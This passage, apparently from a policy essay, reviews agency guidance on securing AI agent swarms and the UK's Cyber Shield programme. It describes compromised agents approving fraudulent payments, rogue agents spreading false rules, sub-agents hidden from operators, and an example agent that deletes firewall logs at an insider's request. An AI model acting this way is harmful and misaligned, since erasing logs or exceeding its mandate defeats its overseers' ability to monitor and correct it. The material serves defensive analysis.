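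The agencies illustrate the danger of poorly controlled privileges with a purchasing agent whose permissions an organisation checks only once, at installation. Other agents come to trust its output. An intruder then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses the agent's access to approve payments. The logs look normal because the payments came from a trusted agent. To prevent this, organisations should give each agent the fewest permissions it needs, recheck them at every privileged request, and stop agents from changing their own permissions.

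These measures limit what a compromised agent can do but don't reveal that it is compromised, so the agencies also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code. This would detect altered code, but not an unaltered agent misled by a false note in shared memory.

The agencies advise operators to record what agents do internally as well as their inputs and outputs, and to keep agents from writing to the logs. Several independent monitoring systems should check agents' reports against system records, and a person should review any request to delete a log. In one of the agencies' examples, an insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies concede that agents can outpace human monitoring and that their logs can be too large and repetitive to be of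 much use. They suggest automated analysis alongside human review.

*Groups of agents.* A section on "rogue agents" warns that one compromised member can spread false information, exploit the others' trust and cause coordinated misbehaviour that is hard to contain. Agents may also create sub-agents that operators can't always see. The main remedy is a trusted register of agents, each with its own cryptographic identity. Operators regularly compare the register with the agents actually running, and other systems refuse any agent that isn't listed. This would have helped after the split in the Xerox worm, when two groups each replaced the other's members. Other systems would have refused the unregistered copies, though the copies could have kept running on the machines they occupied.

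The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. They warn that a rogue agent can exploit consensus, but don't specify how many compromised members the vote should withstand. Human approval also guards against mistakes that all the agents share, if people still read the requests. The agencies insist that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, whereas De Lucia and colleagues' semi-autonomous agent uses its own confidence to decide when to consult an analyst.

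Signed commands, expiring delegations and the register closely match the three ways of binding replacements described earlier, but the agencies don't combine them for that purpose. Their advice on failure suits ordinary office work better than defence. They say an agent should stop and alert a person when it is uncertain, which an intruder could exploit to disable it. The agencies partly allow for this by recommending that systems keep some functions running when others fail.

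### Ranking actions by risk

The agencies suggest classifying each action by its potential impact, the likelihood of harm and how easily people can reverse it. For the booking company, temporarily blocking one hostile address would be low risk, because few customers would notice a mistake and an operator could lift the block in seconds. Wiping the booking server would be high risk, and isolating it would fall in between.

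In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, Dave Chismon explains why defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders political ones. An attacker mostly needs a technique that works, but a defender who wants to isolate a booking server also needs the agreement of the people who depend on it. Ranking defensive actions is a way to get that agreement before an attack, when managers have time to argue about what they would sacrifice.

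A risk ranking made for one agent can be wrong for a swarm. Blocking an address for ten minutes may be low-risk on one computer, but a rule that makes every member block it, and renew the block each time it expires, could cut off a whole group of customers for days. Sharing a rule should therefore count as a separate action, ranked by its effect across the swarm.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

Cyber Shield is the public plan that comes closest to a defence swarm on a national scale. UK security minister Dan Jarvis outlined it in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. It is meant to protect sectors such as energy, water, health care, transport and finance. In May, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said the agency had developed a blueprint. Computer Weekly reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology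 officer of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), later wrote a fuller account.

The plan includes *red* agents, which look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and *blue* agents, which defend systems during an attack. Futurescot describes them as detecting and containing breaches, sharing what they learn and fixing problems automatically. According to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, finding vulnerabilities and threats comes first, and automated repair comes later. This order is prudent because a mistaken repair can take down a service, which is worse than wasting an analyst's time on a false report.

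The agents would be federated, meaning that they cooperate across organisations. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that their owners, in government and outside it, would control them. A hospital's agent could learn from a bank's without coming under the bank's command. This would respect the limits on acting in other people's networks, and each owner could reject a false rule. But if a false rule had already reached 200 organisations, no single operator could withdraw it from all of them. Someone would need the authority to do that or a reliable way to tell every owner.

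teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence* describes standardised agents and approved tools that organisations across the country could adopt. Common standards would make agents easier to inspect and help them work together. They would also increase the risk of common-mode failure, because one flaw in a widely used blue agent could affect hospitals, banks and power companies at once. Owners may also be readier to accept a false lesson from an official national scheme than one from an unknown peer.

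The NCSC lists six core capabilities that the Shield needs. According to SecurityWeek, they include reliable and explainable AI, federated agents, vulnerability discovery and mitigation, and coordinated detection and response. Some still require research, including AI that owners can trust to make safe changes in real time and on a large scale, which automatic repair depends on.

The programme is at an early stage. The NCSC has invited companies, universities and operators of critical infrastructure to take part, and plans to test new capabilities with defenders in government and critical sectors before moving to commercial products. In October 2026, *Cyber Shield* (2026), a page of the NCSC's annual review, still described it as a programme to build agentic detection, analysis and response. That month the NCSC also introduced an AI chapter in its research problem book, which also suggests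 that it considers parts of the field unsettled.

CPO Magazine calls the vision for what the Shield will look like and how it will work "on the vague side". That is fair, but the programme is still seeking partners and could hardly have a finished design. The NCSC itself said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks carry out every stage of an intrusion on real systems, so the case for matching attackers' speed rested partly on a forecast. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that the forecast was reasonable.

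The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a trial in which officials used advanced AI models to look for vulnerabilities in departments' public code. The findings still had to go through the normal process for prioritising, reviewing and repairing flaws, and officials warn against overwhelming the people who run it. Red agents that found weaknesses faster would lengthen the queue unless repairs sped up too. A second phase will add departments, models and private code.

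### Where swarms are missing from the rules

| Document | Compromised members | Shared knowledge | Automatic replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Requires protection against tampering, but only in weapons | No specific rule; changes to a weapon after its first operational tests need further testing | No specific rule |
| June 2026 memorandum | Defines incident response to include malfunctions and attacks | Orders agencies to exchange AI data and models | Silent |
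| EU AI Act | Requires protection against manipulated training data, in high-risk systems | Addresses biased outputs that feed back into learning, in high-risk systems | Silent |
| Joint guidance | Addresses them directly, with identity checks, isolation and monitoring | Warns that errors can spread; no procedure for withdrawing a shared lesson | Covers sub-agents and the register, but not what a replacement inherits |
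| Cyber Shield | No specific rule reported | A central aim, under each owner's control | Not among the reported plans |

Compromised members get the most attention because they resemble a familiar problem, a trusted employee or computer that an intruder has taken over. Shared knowledge appears mostly as a benefit to encourage, and the June memorandum sets a deadline for exchanging it. The agencies recommend rolling agents back to a known good version, but a faulty lesson, such as the rule against the nightly backup, would remain in the group's shared store.
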